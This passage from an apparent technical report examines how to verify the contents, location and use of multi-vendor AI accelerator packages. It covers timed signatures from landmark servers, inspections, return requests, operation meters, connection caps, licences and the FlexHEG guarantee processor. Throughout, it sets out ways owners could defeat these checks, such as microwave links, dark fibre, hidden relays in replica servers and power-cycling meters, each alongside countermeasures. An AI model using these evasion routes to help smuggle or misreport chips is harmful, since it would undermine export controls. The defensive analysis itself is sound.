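Physical rework is harder to prevent with cryptography, so its difficulty matters. SemiAnalysis' *AI Expansion* describes how the Taiwanese foundry TSMC attaches compute and memory dies to an interposer in its CoWoS process. TSMC forms tiny copper pillars with solder tips on the interposer, places the dies on them and melts the solder. Reheating the package could in principle release a die, but it would probably also loosen the neighbouring dies. A workshop fitting a replacement would have to align thousands of joints without the factory's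 equipment.

The best-known allegation of reuse concerns HBM that reached China beside a cheap logic die. In *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) say they think the suppliers used low-temperature solder to make the memory easy to recover, so the weak solder is not a laboratory finding. In the later *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) describe the logic chips as non-functional and say they believe the shipments have stopped.

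If the account is right, memory can survive removal from a package designed to be taken apart. The account doesn't show that a workshop could remove a stack from an ordinary accelerator, where strong joints hold it beside valuable dies, and it doesn't cover reusing compute dies. For a verifier, the main lesson is that the packager can make rework easier. If E used weak solder in F's package, no signature would reveal it, but a laboratory could detect it by heating a sample from each batch and recording the temperature at which the dies come loose.

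Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) also covers the Korean memory in the dismantled Ascend 910C processors, but that memory doesn't prove reuse either. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues estimate that Samsung sent seven million stacks to China in the month between the announcement of the US memory controls and their enforcement, so Huawei had plenty of new stacks and little need to recover old ones. Without a signed history for each stack, an examiner can't easily tell whether it is new or reused.

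Moving a whole package to another circuit board is simpler because the workshop doesn't have to separate any dies. Every key, measurement and manifest entry stays the same, so the attestation still passes. A pass correctly confirms the package's contents, but it doesn't show which server the package is in.

Legitimate repairs require an updated manifest. Suppose an authorised workshop replaces a broken A3 with a new chiplet, A5. F signs a second version of the manifest that lists A5, withdraws the first version, and asks A to mark A3 as scrapped. The verifier must get the current version from F, because an owner could otherwise supply whichever version matched the dies then in the package. The repair also requires new versions of any paired keys and wiring-delay measurements. This gives the workshop the same role that E had at assembly, so it should not run the first check itself. A replaced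 memory stack has no key, so F could rely on little more than the workshop's statement and a speed test.

### Whether AuthenTree adapts to added and removed chiplets

Such repairs would be simpler if the authentication system adjusted itself to new parts. AuthenTree splits the checking among several of the integrator's chiplets. Tashdid and colleagues claim that when chiplets are added or removed, it can reorganise its tree of checkers and its shared secret "without global resets or full system re-authorization".

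The paper argues for this claim but does not demonstrate it. The experiment closest to removing a chiplet leaves out one checker's share of the secret, and authentication then fails instead of adapting to the checker's absence. The paper also describes authentication as a one-time event and does not report how long it takes to distribute new shares.

A convincing test would start with a working package, remove one checker and give new shares to the rest. It would then show that genuine chiplets still pass and that the removed checker's old share no longer works. A second test would add a chiplet and measure how long the changes take.

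Such a test would also have to settle who can start the reorganisation. If F must sign each change, an owner cannot repair a package without F's help. But if the owner can start it alone, a workshop that has swapped A3 for another die could make the package accept the new one.

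## Verifying where the package is

An accurate manifest of the dies in package 17 remains accurate if the owner ships the package to another country. A location reported by the package is not much help, because the owner controls its network address and the software that produces the report. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that attackers can fake GPS signals and that real ones often can't get through the walls of a data centre. Most proposals therefore measure the time a signal takes to reach the chip and return, which the owner can lengthen but cannot reduce below a physical limit.

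### Timing a reply

A trusted landmark server at a known place sends the chip a nonce and starts a clock. The chip signs the nonce, and the landmark stops the clock when the signature arrives. The delay limits how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = signal speed × (round-trip time − processing time) ÷ 2

A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the verifier receives a reply 10 milliseconds after sending its request, and the processing time is negligible, the chip is at most 200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 kilometres away. Each further millisecond of unexplained delay adds 100 kilometres to this limit, whether the cause is distance, a busy router or a slow chip.

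Suppose F's package is licensed for a data centre in Kuala Lumpur, and the nearest landmark is in Singapore, about 300 kilometres away. The round trip takes at least 3 milliseconds. Cables don't run straight and routers add delay, so a reply from Kuala Lumpur might take 8 milliseconds, which puts the package within 800 kilometres of Singapore. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore and the mainland is farther, so this reply rules out both. The package could still be outside Malaysia, because Singapore and much of Sumatra are also within 800 kilometres.

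Two mistakes can make the calculated distance too small. The first is to assume that signals travel at their speed in ordinary fibre, about 200 kilometres a millisecond. Radio signals travel through air at about 300 kilometres a millisecond, so an owner with a chain of microwave links could answer within 10 milliseconds from 1,500 kilometres away. The second is to subtract the chip's usual processing time instead of the shortest it could achieve. If the verifier allows 5 milliseconds for a signature that the owner can produce in 3, it underestimates the distance by 200 kilometres.

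Processing time is a serious problem for the fingerprints that Tee and Happel want to use in place of stored keys, because each run takes about 2.9 seconds. They note that if the running time is inconsistent, an owner could hide extra travel time in it. They don't report how much the running time varies, but a 1% variation would be 29 milliseconds. That would add 2,900 kilometres to the package's possible distance, more than separates Singapore from Hainan. With 8 milliseconds of network delay, the variation would have to stay below about 0.4% for the check to rule out Hainan.

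If the verifier instead timed a quick signature and asked for the fingerprint separately, an owner who had extracted the key could sign in Kuala Lumpur while the GPU computed its fingerprint in China.

### A network of landmarks

One landmark gives only a circle, so a practical system needs several. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a proposal that draws on interviews with seven professors, describes the process in seven steps:

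1. The operator sets up landmarks, often on rented cloud servers, with more of them near the borders of restricted countries.
2. The landmarks ping each other. They know the distances between them, so they can work out how far signals usually get in a given time on the local routes.
3. The chip's owner opens the data centre's firewall to the landmarks.
4. The chip connects to one landmark and proves its identity with a certificate from the factory.
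5. That landmark passes the chip's address to others near the claimed location. Each one measures the delay repeatedly, typically 20 times, and keeps the shortest result, because congestion can only lengthen a reply.
6. Each landmark converts its delay into a maximum distance and signs the result. The chip is probably in the area where the circles overlap.
7. The operator repeats the check over hours or days, and treats a chip as suspicious only if the bad results continue.

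Step 2 makes the circles smaller but weakens the guarantee. The proposal sets its distance limit so that about 5% of the landmarks' own measurements fall outside it. The limit also assumes ordinary internet routes. If measurements around Singapore give a limit of 600 kilometres for a 10-millisecond delay, an owner with a straight private cable could still be 1,000 kilometres away. The local limits are good for choosing which packages to investigate, but the verifier should rely on the physical limit against a well-equipped owner.

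Local networks can also make an honest owner look suspicious. Some internet providers route domestic traffic through another country, and some cloud companies' private networks add delays, so the operator has to choose landmark sites carefully.

Published tests on ordinary networks have located machines to within about 100 kilometres, using 80 landmarks in Europe and 450 in the United States. According to the proposal, this is accurate enough to tell whether a chip is still in its permitted country, but somebody still has to test the accuracy in the countries concerned. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports a more optimistic estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) of about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best. To reach this accuracy, the verifier would have to account for all but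 a third of a millisecond of the delay.

Even 32 kilometres is too coarse to show which side of some borders a package is on. Only a narrow strait separates Singapore from the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru, so a package could move between data centres in the two countries without a clear change in its delay. The US now requires a licence to export advanced chips to either country (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*), and a licence for one may not cover the other.

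An attacker could also take over a landmark and report false delays. Suppose five landmarks surround Kuala Lumpur and the package is secretly in China. If one short delay were enough to pass, the attacker would need to control only one landmark. If the verifier requires short delays from at least three, an attacker who controls two can't make the package pass. Nor can that attacker make a package that is in Kuala Lumpur fail, because the other three landmarks are enough for it to pass. The seven-step proposal uses a more elaborate method that also tolerates some landmarks reporting false delays.

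### Which chiplet the delay locates

In F's package, the landmark's nonce arrives at B's input/output chiplet, but the compute chiplets' signing keys are in A's dies. The delay limits how far away a die can be only if that die signs the nonce, so the result depends on which dies sign it.

| Who answers | What the delay locates | What the owner could still do |
|---|---|---|
| B's chiplet signs | B's chiplet | Use A's compute chiplets in another country |
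| A1 signs and B's chiplet forwards the reply | A1 | Move A2, A3 and A4 |
| B's chiplet returns the nonce unsigned and A1 signs later | Whatever device returned the nonce | Leave a cheap substitute in Kuala Lumpur |
| All four compute chiplets and B's chiplet sign | Each of the five dies separately | Keep the dies apart, as long as each is close enough |

Single-vendor accelerators already raise a similar problem. Most of them can't run the network protocol themselves, so the server's main processor handles the messages. *Location Verification for AI Chips* therefore says that this processor should only relay what the accelerator has signed, and must not be able to copy the accelerator's key or use it remotely. B's chiplet would be the relay in F's package. It could delay or drop a reply, making the package look farther away or absent, but it could not make a compute chiplet look closer without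 A's key.

The clock that measures the delay should therefore be in the landmark, and every compute chiplet should have a signing key. If B's chiplet measured the delay, its firmware could report any number. Having A1 sign that number would not help, because the signature would prove only that A1 had received it.

The order of signing also affects the distance bound. In the composite attestation, B's chiplet collects the compute chiplets' replies and then signs the whole collection. Suppose each signature takes 2 milliseconds. If B's chiplet queries the four compute chiplets in turn and then adds its own signature, the reply leaves the package 10 milliseconds after the nonce arrives, which adds 1,000 kilometres to the bound. If all four sign at the same time and B's chiplet forwards each signature immediately, signing adds only 200 kilometres. The firmware measurements and the layout can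 follow later, because nobody needs to time them.

*AI Compute Governance*, a forum post, suggests measuring network delay separately from the time taken by the cryptographic exchange, to reduce false alarms. This is safe only if the response to the timed ping also depends on the chip's key. Otherwise the owner could leave a simple device in the data centre to answer the ping after moving the chip elsewhere.

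Four separate signatures also let the verifier compare reply times. The replies travel along the same internet route, so most of the network's delay affects them equally. If A1 and A2 consistently reply after 8 milliseconds but A3 and A4 after 18, the route can't explain the difference, but a relay to chiplets 1,000 kilometres away could. The owner could hide the difference by delaying the replies from A1 and A2. All four would then take 18 milliseconds, which would raise the distance bound to 1,800 kilometres for each and exceed a strict limit on the total delay.

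Passing this test doesn't show that the chiplets are together. Two chiplets that are each within 800 kilometres of Singapore could be up to 1,600 kilometres apart. The verifier would need the timing checks on the package's internal links to set a tighter limit.

### The H100 prototype and NVIDIA's software

Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version of the delay check has worked on NVIDIA's H100, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* also mentions a successful demonstration. The H100 already has the signing key the method needs, but it has only one compute die, so the prototype could not test how several vendors' chiplets should share the work.

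NVIDIA's own product, Fleet Intelligence, is mainly a monitoring service. The company announced it in December 2025 as optional software and made it generally available, free of charge, in May 2026. According to NVIDIA, a program that customers install on their servers reads the GPUs' usage, power, temperature and faults, and sends the data to NVIDIA's cloud. On the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, it also collects signed measurements daily or on request, and NVIDIA compares them with its reference values. The older Hopper GPUs can also sign measurements, but the service does not collect them.

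It is less clear how the service establishes a location. The dashboard shows "the physical location of GPUs currently in operation", according to TechSpot, and NVIDIA's description groups machines by the site where the customer enrolled them. That description does not mention timed challenges from landmarks, but Avellar and Grunewald say NVIDIA has confirmed it is developing a check based on delays to its own servers, which should appear first on Blackwell chips. In December 2026, CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026), citing The Register, reported that the software already collects the network delay along with other data, and that the chip's certificate signs all of it. The signature adds little if the customer's server measures that delay, but if NVIDIA's servers time a signed reply, the delay limits how far the chip can be from them.

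On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. It says customers can use the tool to verify the identity and location of their products in BIS audits, and that the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Voltgrid News notes that nobody outside NVIDIA has checked this number, and that the company has not given a start date or said which GPUs the requirement covers. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that NVIDIA hasn't specified how it will verify locations during audits, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that it hasn't disclosed any penalties for companies that fail to comply.

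NVIDIA may be able to do more than it has announced. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the Chip Security Act, told *MIT Technology Review* that company representatives had privately said they could meet the bill's location requirements. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) quotes him recalling their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". He said they never put this in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine. Foster has an interest in the bill, so his account is weak evidence on its own, but it fits NVIDIA's confirmed work on delays. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), NVIDIA told Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not say whether the software could prevent smuggling.

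Cost is probably not the main obstacle. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates from an earlier paper, IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, of less than $1 million for the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a landmark network. Spread over 100,000 GPUs, the network would cost $25 to $125 per GPU a year, a tiny share of the price of an AI accelerator. F would pay more for the firmware, because A would have to make its chiplets sign quickly and B would have to forward the replies without waiting.

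### The dispute over location checks

In *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (May 2025), Hoefer argued that owners could easily disable location pings or route them through proxy servers. The point about proxies is a good objection to any check that relies on a network address. It is much weaker against a timed signature, because a proxy in Kuala Lumpur would have to forward the nonce to the die that holds the key. If that die is in China, the extra distance makes the response measurably later.

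Owners have better ways to cheat. They can add delay to hide where a chip is, so a verifier has to follow up persistently slow replies, even though some come from honest owners with poor connections. They can also shorten the delay with "dark fibre", private cables that avoid the detours of the public internet. This helps most near a border. It can't make a chip in Hainan appear to be in Kuala Lumpur, because even a perfect fibre between Singapore and Hainan has a round-trip time of 20 milliseconds. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* acknowledges that software checks are easier to deceive than tamper-proof hardware, but describes them as a strong deterrent for large data centres, where a smuggler would have to fake the location of thousands of chips.

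Hoefer's point about disabling the pings is harder to answer. A package switched off in a Malaysian warehouse looks the same as one running in China without an internet connection, because neither exchanges pings. Avellar and Grunewald add that the method works only after installation, so it would miss a package diverted on its way to the data centre. Carrier tracking and warehouse receipts can cover part of this gap, although smugglers can forge documents. For deliberately offline sites, *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group, suggests periodic in-person audits.

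The verifier therefore needs to set a deadline for acting when a package stops replying. If it checks every week and sends an inspector after two missed replies, a smuggler has at least two weeks after the last reply before anyone comes to look. ynet's *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?* reports CSET's finding that pings reveal smuggling only after it has happened and cannot switch the chip off. *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggests that chips could slow down or stop after failed checks, but only once the system has proved accurate. The Chip Security Act would not let the government require such a mechanism. Foster plans a stricter bill for early 2027, under which a chip would not operate without a valid licence.

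Hoefer also warns that a tracking system would tell attackers where sensitive computers are. The delay check reveals little, since it needs only a nonce and a signature and gives an area tens or hundreds of kilometres wide. Fleet Intelligence collects much more, including how hard each GPU is working, which could show when a customer is training a model and how large the job is. NVIDIA says the program only reads data and has published its source code, so customers can check what it sends, but the data still goes to NVIDIA. The privacy objection is therefore stronger against Fleet Intelligence, which NVIDIA now requires, than against the delay check that most experts discuss.

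How burdensome location checks are for lawful owners depends partly on what they get in return. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a US server company with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that the new US rules were "another hurdle" for customers who had already passed screening. But he said his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped those customers get approval. CNAS (2025) proposed software that lets an owner prove that a chip is not in China. An owner who can do this easily should face fewer visits from inspectors, unless the check often fails for no good reason.

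### Inspectors and replica servers

Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET consider pings and physical inspections the two best methods for verifying a chip's location. They find pings more cost-effective and recommend supplementing them with a few inspections. Avellar and Grunewald also propose using delay checks first, with inspections for risky exports and suspicious results. Their ratings of effectiveness appear below, beside what each method could reveal about F's package.

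| Method | Effectiveness, as Avellar and Grunewald rate it | Can it check a package that is switched off? | Can it check the contents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Low | Yes | Only what the documents list |
| Delay check | High | No | Only chiplets that sign |
| Visit by an inspector | High | Partly, from its label | Only chiplets that sign during the visit |
| Fixed cameras or a live video tour | Medium | Partly, from its label | No |
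| Request to return a package | High | Yes | Yes, in a laboratory |

The replica servers alleged in the 2026 Super Micro indictment show how a visit can fail. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the three accused men include an executive and another senior employee. They also report that one of the three allegedly posed as an assistant from the data centre's local law firm during the inspection.

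Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors get the names of the company's representatives in advance and check their credentials on arrival. Inspectors should also look for signs of tampering on the labels. Serial numbers are useful for a quick first check, but a signed attestation from a working chip is stronger evidence.

A more ambitious fraudster could also pass the attestation check by hiding a small relay in the replica that forwards the inspector's nonce to the real package in China and returns a valid signature. The inspector can guard against this by bringing a portable landmark and timing the reply, since a signal from Kuala Lumpur to Hainan and back needs well over 10 milliseconds. A simpler precaution is to disconnect the server from all outside networks before sending the nonce. Unless the replica has a hidden radio link, any valid reply must then come from inside the building.

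Inspecting a site by video costs less than traveling to it. Fixed cameras can monitor the site continuously, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest placing each camera in view of another, which would record any tampering. Alternatively, an employee can carry a camera through the building while an auditor gives instructions. Software can now generate convincing video in real time, so the auditor should request actions that nobody could have prepared for, such as holding up a new code or opening a particular rack. Neither kind of video can show how many compute chiplets a closed package holds.

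All these inspections also require inspectors to know where to look. Avellar and Grunewald note that early nuclear inspections focused on individual facilities, which contributed to the failure to discover Iraq's secret weapons programme. An undeclared data centre will likewise be missing from an inspector's list.

### Asking for a package back

Avellar and Grunewald propose a system of return requests, in which BIS would keep a register of controlled chips, select serial numbers at random, and give owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. A late or missing chip would lead to an investigation. The offices would need secure storage and staff trained to recognise a replica or a swapped serial number, so the paper suggests starting in a few high-risk countries such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

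A small random sample can expose large-scale smuggling. Suppose an owner has 10,000 packages and has sent 1,000 of them to China. Twenty random requests would have about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of including at least one missing package. If only 100 packages are missing, the chance falls to about 18%, and BIS would need about 300 requests to raise it to 95%.

Data centres already replace faulty parts, so the extra work should be manageable. In a study of 1,056 NVIDIA GPUs at a US supercomputing centre, about 0.45% needed physical replacement each year. BIS could lend owners replacement chips from a reserve while it examines theirs. With F's package, the owner might have to send a whole circuit board, which would take more computing power out of service than sending a single GPU.

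A smuggler might be able to bring one package back before the deadline, since a flight from southern China to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours. Avellar and Grunewald want owners to use an established courier, whose records should show where the parcel was sent from. BIS could also send a timed nonce to the selected package just before making the request, when the owner has had no chance to move it.

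A returned package also provides the best opportunity to check what F's product contains. A laboratory could X-ray the package, count the compute chiplets, and send each one a nonce without relying on the owner's network. This would reveal removed and undeclared chiplets.

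## Verifying what the package is used for

A laboratory can count the chiplets in a returned package, but it cannot tell what they computed while the owner had them. The same chiplets can run a finished AI model for customers or help train a new one, and a rule may allow one use but forbid the other. Researchers have proposed four kinds of check, which support different conclusions.

| Task | Place of measurement in F's package | Signed statement | What a verifier can infer |
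|---|---|---|---|
| Count operations | Counters in each compute chiplet | Each chiplet signs its total | How much work the counted dies have done |
| Limit connections | Network links, mostly in B's chiplet | B's chiplet signs a list of the packages it exchanges data with and the limit in force | How many packages could have worked closely together |
| Require a licence | A meter in each compute chiplet | An authority signs each licence | The most work the package can have done |
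| Prove properties of a workload | Memory, instructions and network traffic | A trusted processor signs hashes of the code and data, or a statement that the work met a rule | What kind of work the package did, if the record is complete |

The package can include its own statements in the composite attestation, so the new difficulty lies in the measurements.

### Counting operations

Regulators use the number of operations in a training run as a rough measure of how capable the resulting model may be. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report runs above 10²⁶ operations until another order revoked it in January 2025.

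F's package can perform 320 trillion operations a second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose it averages 40% of that rate for 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds:

320 × 10¹² × 0.40 × 7.776 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.0 × 10²¹ operations

A run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days would therefore take about 100,000 packages.

If the verifier receives only three of the four compute chiplets' counts, it misses a quarter of the total. An owner with 120,000 packages could then perform 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations but report 9.0 × 10²⁵, which is under a limit of 10²⁶. The verifier can tell from the assembly manifest that four counts are due, but only if F listed all four chiplets.

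According to Ansari, NVIDIA's H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses and network traffic, but its designers meant them for debugging. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that users can reset such counters, and proposes secure meters that reset only on an authorised event, such as a licence renewal.

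A meter also has to keep its total when the power goes off. Flash memory can hold the total, but it wears out if the chip writes to it constantly. If a chiplet saved its count only once an hour, an owner could keep the saved total from ever increasing by cutting the power after 59 minutes each time. O'Gara's group suggests either including a capacitor with enough charge to save the latest value as the power fails, or adding a fixed amount to the total at every start. In this example, the fixed amount would have to cover an hour at full speed, about 2.9 × 10¹⁷ operations for one compute chiplet.

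### Counts from different vendors

A company that designs the whole package can decide what its counters count, but F has to combine several companies' definitions. A's counter might record a multiplication and an addition as one operation, although they count as two under the export rules. It would then show 5.0 × 10²⁰ for the 90 days instead of 1.0 × 10²¹. Precision matters too, because A's chiplets perform twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones. A should therefore report a separate total for each precision and define the totals in its endorsement.

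Other vendors' parts may also compute. Some network equipment adds up results from several accelerators as they pass through, and B's chiplet could do the same. Petrie and Aarne (2025) write in *Part II* of a series on verification hardware that memory makers such as Samsung are trying to add processors to HBM. If C sold such stacks, A's counters would not include the operations that the memory performed.

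Programmable logic has no standard operation count, because a multiplier exists only while the owner's circuit includes one. The verifier could use an upper limit instead. Suppose the programmable region in B's chiplet can hold at most 1,000 multiply-and-add units, running at 500 million cycles a second. It could perform 1,000 × 2 × 500 million = 1 trillion operations a second, or 0.3% of the package's rate, so the verifier could add this maximum to every count. For a large FPGA chiplet, the maximum would greatly overstate most owners' work, so the verifier would need a record of every circuit the owner loaded and the number of operations each performs per cycle.

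Power use is a cross-check that does not depend on any vendor's definition, but Ansari found no published study of how often other heavy computing is mistaken for AI training when judged by power use.

### Limiting connections

Training a large model requires many accelerators to exchange results quickly, so limiting the connections between them can restrict training without anyone counting operations. If F's packages could work together only in groups of 1,000, a group running at 40% utilisation would need about 25 years to perform 10²⁶ operations.

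O'Gara and colleagues describe two designs for limiting which chips can communicate. With a fixed set, the chips in a group exchange data at high speed only with each other. With an adjustable cap, each chip checks the cryptographic identity of the chips that contact it and refuses any beyond a limit, which only a trusted authority can raise. The cap would suit a working data centre better, because operators regularly have to replace broken parts.

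Either limit has to cover every route out of the package. B's chiplet can enforce a limit on its own links, but if F also connects A's chiplets directly to those in neighbouring packages, that traffic bypasses B's chiplet. Owners could also send data through the server's main processor, though more slowly.

A few compromised packages would be enough to bridge groups, since only each group's averaged results have to cross, but hiding most of a 10²⁶-operation run from secure counters would require tampering with tens of thousands of packages.

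Newer training methods also need less communication. Ansari cites INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), whose developers synchronised their sites once every 38 minutes. If each exchange carried two bytes per parameter, a site would send 20 gigabytes each time, or an average of about 9 megabytes a second. A proposal that grew out of a BIS request for comment would limit chips to less than 1 gigabyte a second outside an approved group. That limit is more than 100 times too high to prevent such a run. But leading models are much larger, and it is unclear whether these methods work at that scale.

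*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests much tighter limits, for example 128 chips with fast links to each other and a very slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry the text that a finished model reads and writes, but not the updates that the chips would have to exchange in a larger training run.

### Licences that run out

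An offline licence is a signed file that allows a chip to do a certain amount of work. The owner can deliver it on a memory stick, so the chip does not need an internet connection. For one of A's compute chiplets, the procedure would be:

1. An authority signs a licence containing the chiplet's device number, a licence number and an allowance of operations.
2. The chiplet checks the signature with a public key in unalterable memory. It also checks that the device number is its own and that the licence number is higher than the last one it accepted, so the owner cannot reuse or share a licence.
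3. A meter subtracts each operation from the allowance.
4. When the allowance reaches zero, the chiplet stops or slows down. One scheme from the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, would leave it with 1% of its performance.

A package allowance of 1.0 × 10²¹ operations would last 90 days at 40% utilisation, or 36 days at full speed. The authority can use its own records to calculate the most work the package could have done, without any reply from the package. But it cannot tell from those records whether the owner has disabled the meter.

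An owner could also leave packages idle and save up licences for one large run. To prevent this, each licence needs an expiry date, and the chiplet needs a clock that the owner cannot slow down or reset.

Many states would object to a foreign authority controlling their chips in this way. The licence check could also be bypassed in F's package if only B's chiplet performs it, because a workshop could replace that chiplet with one that always approves. Each of A's chiplets should therefore check its own licence, so 100,000 packages would need 400,000 licences.

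A design by James Petrie, who co-wrote *Part II*, goes further and spreads thousands of small licence checks across a single die, each controlling a piece of circuitry that the chip needs. Ten thousand checks, with fewer than 40,000 transistors each, would take up about 0.5% of an H100's transistors. Ansari thinks this transistor budget is tight once designers add protection against attackers who measure power use or disturb the voltage.

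### Proving what kind of work it was

Counts alone do not distinguish training a model from running one. Petrie and Aarne imagine a developer who claims to use 80% of a data centre's computing to run finished models and 20% to train new ones, but who actually uses all of it for one large training run.

One response, which Scher and Thiergart describe, is for the developer to declare each job and the verifier to re-run parts of the declared jobs in a data centre that both sides trust. The verifier then checks whether the unexplained computation is large enough to break the rule. Suppose the developer accounts for 80% of the 10²⁶ operations that 100,000 of F's packages performed. The other 20%, or 2 × 10²⁵ operations, is too little for a forbidden run of 10²⁶ but enough for one above the EU's threshold.

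A cheaper method is to recognise training from its pattern of power use and network traffic. Ansari reports 95% accuracy for programs that do this in data centres whose owners cooperate. Nobody has systematically tested these programs against owners who disguise their work, for example by adding irrelevant computation.

Signed records can provide stronger evidence. The companies EQTY Lab and Mithril Security are developing software that uses the hardware's keys to sign a record of the code and data in a training run. An honest developer could use this to prove how it trained a model, but another developer could run a forbidden job without the software.

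Alternatively, the chip could hash its memory at random times. The owner would later hand over the full memory contents, the code and the data, and an auditor would check that running the code on the data turns each snapshot into the next. In F's package, the model sits in C's memory stacks, which connect directly to A's chiplets. A's chiplets would have to take the snapshots themselves or let another chiplet read the memory. Petrie and Aarne note that NVIDIA's current system for protecting customers' data blocks other companies' devices from reading a GPU's memory, so a designer might have to weaken that protection to add the snapshots.

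### The FlexHEG proposal

Petrie and Aarne's report, commissioned by the British research funding agency ARIA, describes Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (FlexHEG), a system meant to support all four tasks. Its central part is the guarantee processor, which is small, has a published design, and checks the accelerator's instructions and traffic against a rule. It can sign a certificate showing only that the work met the rule, so the owner does not have to reveal the model.

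An interlock puts the guarantee processor's checks on the path that all data must take into and out of the accelerator, so the processor can block data as well as inspect it. A secure enclosure protects both from physical tampering.

In the most ambitious version, the developer's software declares each operation as the accelerator performs it. The guarantee processor recomputes a random sample and compares the results. Petrie and Aarne suggest giving this processor about 1/192 of the accelerator's computing power, which would be 1.7 trillion operations a second for F's package. If it rechecks one declared step in 192 and the owner falsifies 1,000 steps, it has about a 0.5% chance of missing them all. These checks expose false declarations but not undeclared work, so the verifier still needs an independent count.

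The interlock can also combine counts from many packages without counting the same work twice. Suppose package 17 performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to package 18, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. If package 18 reports a single total of 3,000 and package 17 adds its own 2,000, the total becomes 5,000 instead of 3,000. Petrie and Aarne avoid this by keeping a separate entry for each source:

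1. When a package starts, its interlock creates a new session number and sets that session's count to zero.
2. Whenever it sends data, it attaches a log of every session that could have contributed to the data, with each one's count.
3. The receiving interlock adds any new sessions to its own log. If it already has a session, it keeps the higher count.

Package 17 then has one entry of 2,000 and one of 1,000. Each entry takes 28 bytes, so a log of 100,000 packages would be 2.8 megabytes, which is small compared with the data accelerators usually exchange.

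F would still have to specify which parts may create entries. If A's chiplets and B's interlock each entered the same work under their own session numbers, the log would count that work twice. The interlock does not measure operations itself. Petrie and Aarne assume it gets the local count from the chip's counters, the instructions or the power use, so the count still depends on A's definitions.

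An owner could also get around a limit on operations per run by saving a partly trained model, restarting the packages and loading the model as if it were ordinary input. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor check the origin of large inputs, or that the system accept them only after a delay. They estimate that with a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run and a three-month delay, reaching 10²⁷ operations in stages would take at least 30 months.

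### Where to put the guarantee processor

| Place | What it can inspect | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate chiplet inside the package | Links that F routes through it | F can choose its maker, and it is hard to remove | Direct links between compute and memory bypass it |
| Network part | Traffic that enters or leaves through it | It can see which packages work together | It sees little of the work inside the package |
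| Same enclosure as the whole package | Whatever its connections allow | Tampering with the wiring leaves traces or triggers a response | The enclosure complicates cooling and repair |

Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising part for outside developers to modify, because a data centre can replace it with another company's card. F's package would lose most of this advantage because B's network chiplet is bonded to the interposer. F could add an interlock to an external card, but that card would handle only the traffic that leaves the package.

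Monitoring closer to the memory gives a better view but requires handling far more data. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting an H100's traffic would take about 0.5% of the chip's computing power for its general-purpose server link, 3% for its fast links to other GPUs, and 11% for its memory traffic. These estimates are rough, and dedicated circuits could be more efficient.

The enclosure can be tamper-evident, so an inspector can tell if somebody has opened it, or it can respond to an intrusion by deleting keys or destroying the chip. Some designs use the enclosure's wall as a PUF, so drilling through it destroys the key even if the enclosure has no battery. But the enclosure has to let out as much as 1,200 watts of heat from a single NVIDIA B200.

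A larger enclosure, such as one around a rack, is easier to design but harder to keep sealed. At the 0.45% annual replacement rate from the US supercomputing study, a rack of 72 accelerators would need about one replacement every three years. Other parts fail too. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 GPUs, it recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days and attributed most of the unexpected ones to hardware. A sealed rack would therefore need spare accelerators, or a repair procedure that nobody could use to hide tampering.

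Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, although they cannot estimate the cost per device.

### How ready the mechanisms are

Ansari rates each mechanism on a four-point scale. "Near-term" means the mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research, and "requires R&D" means it is plausible but lacks a working prototype.

| Task | Ansari's rating |
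|---|---|
| Count operations on the chip | Requires R&D |
| Limit connections | Near-term for outside limits on a cluster's size, speculative for limits built into chips |
| Enforce a licence in hardware | Requires R&D |
| Prove properties of a workload | Currently deployable for recognising training in cooperative clouds, requires R&D for signed proof |

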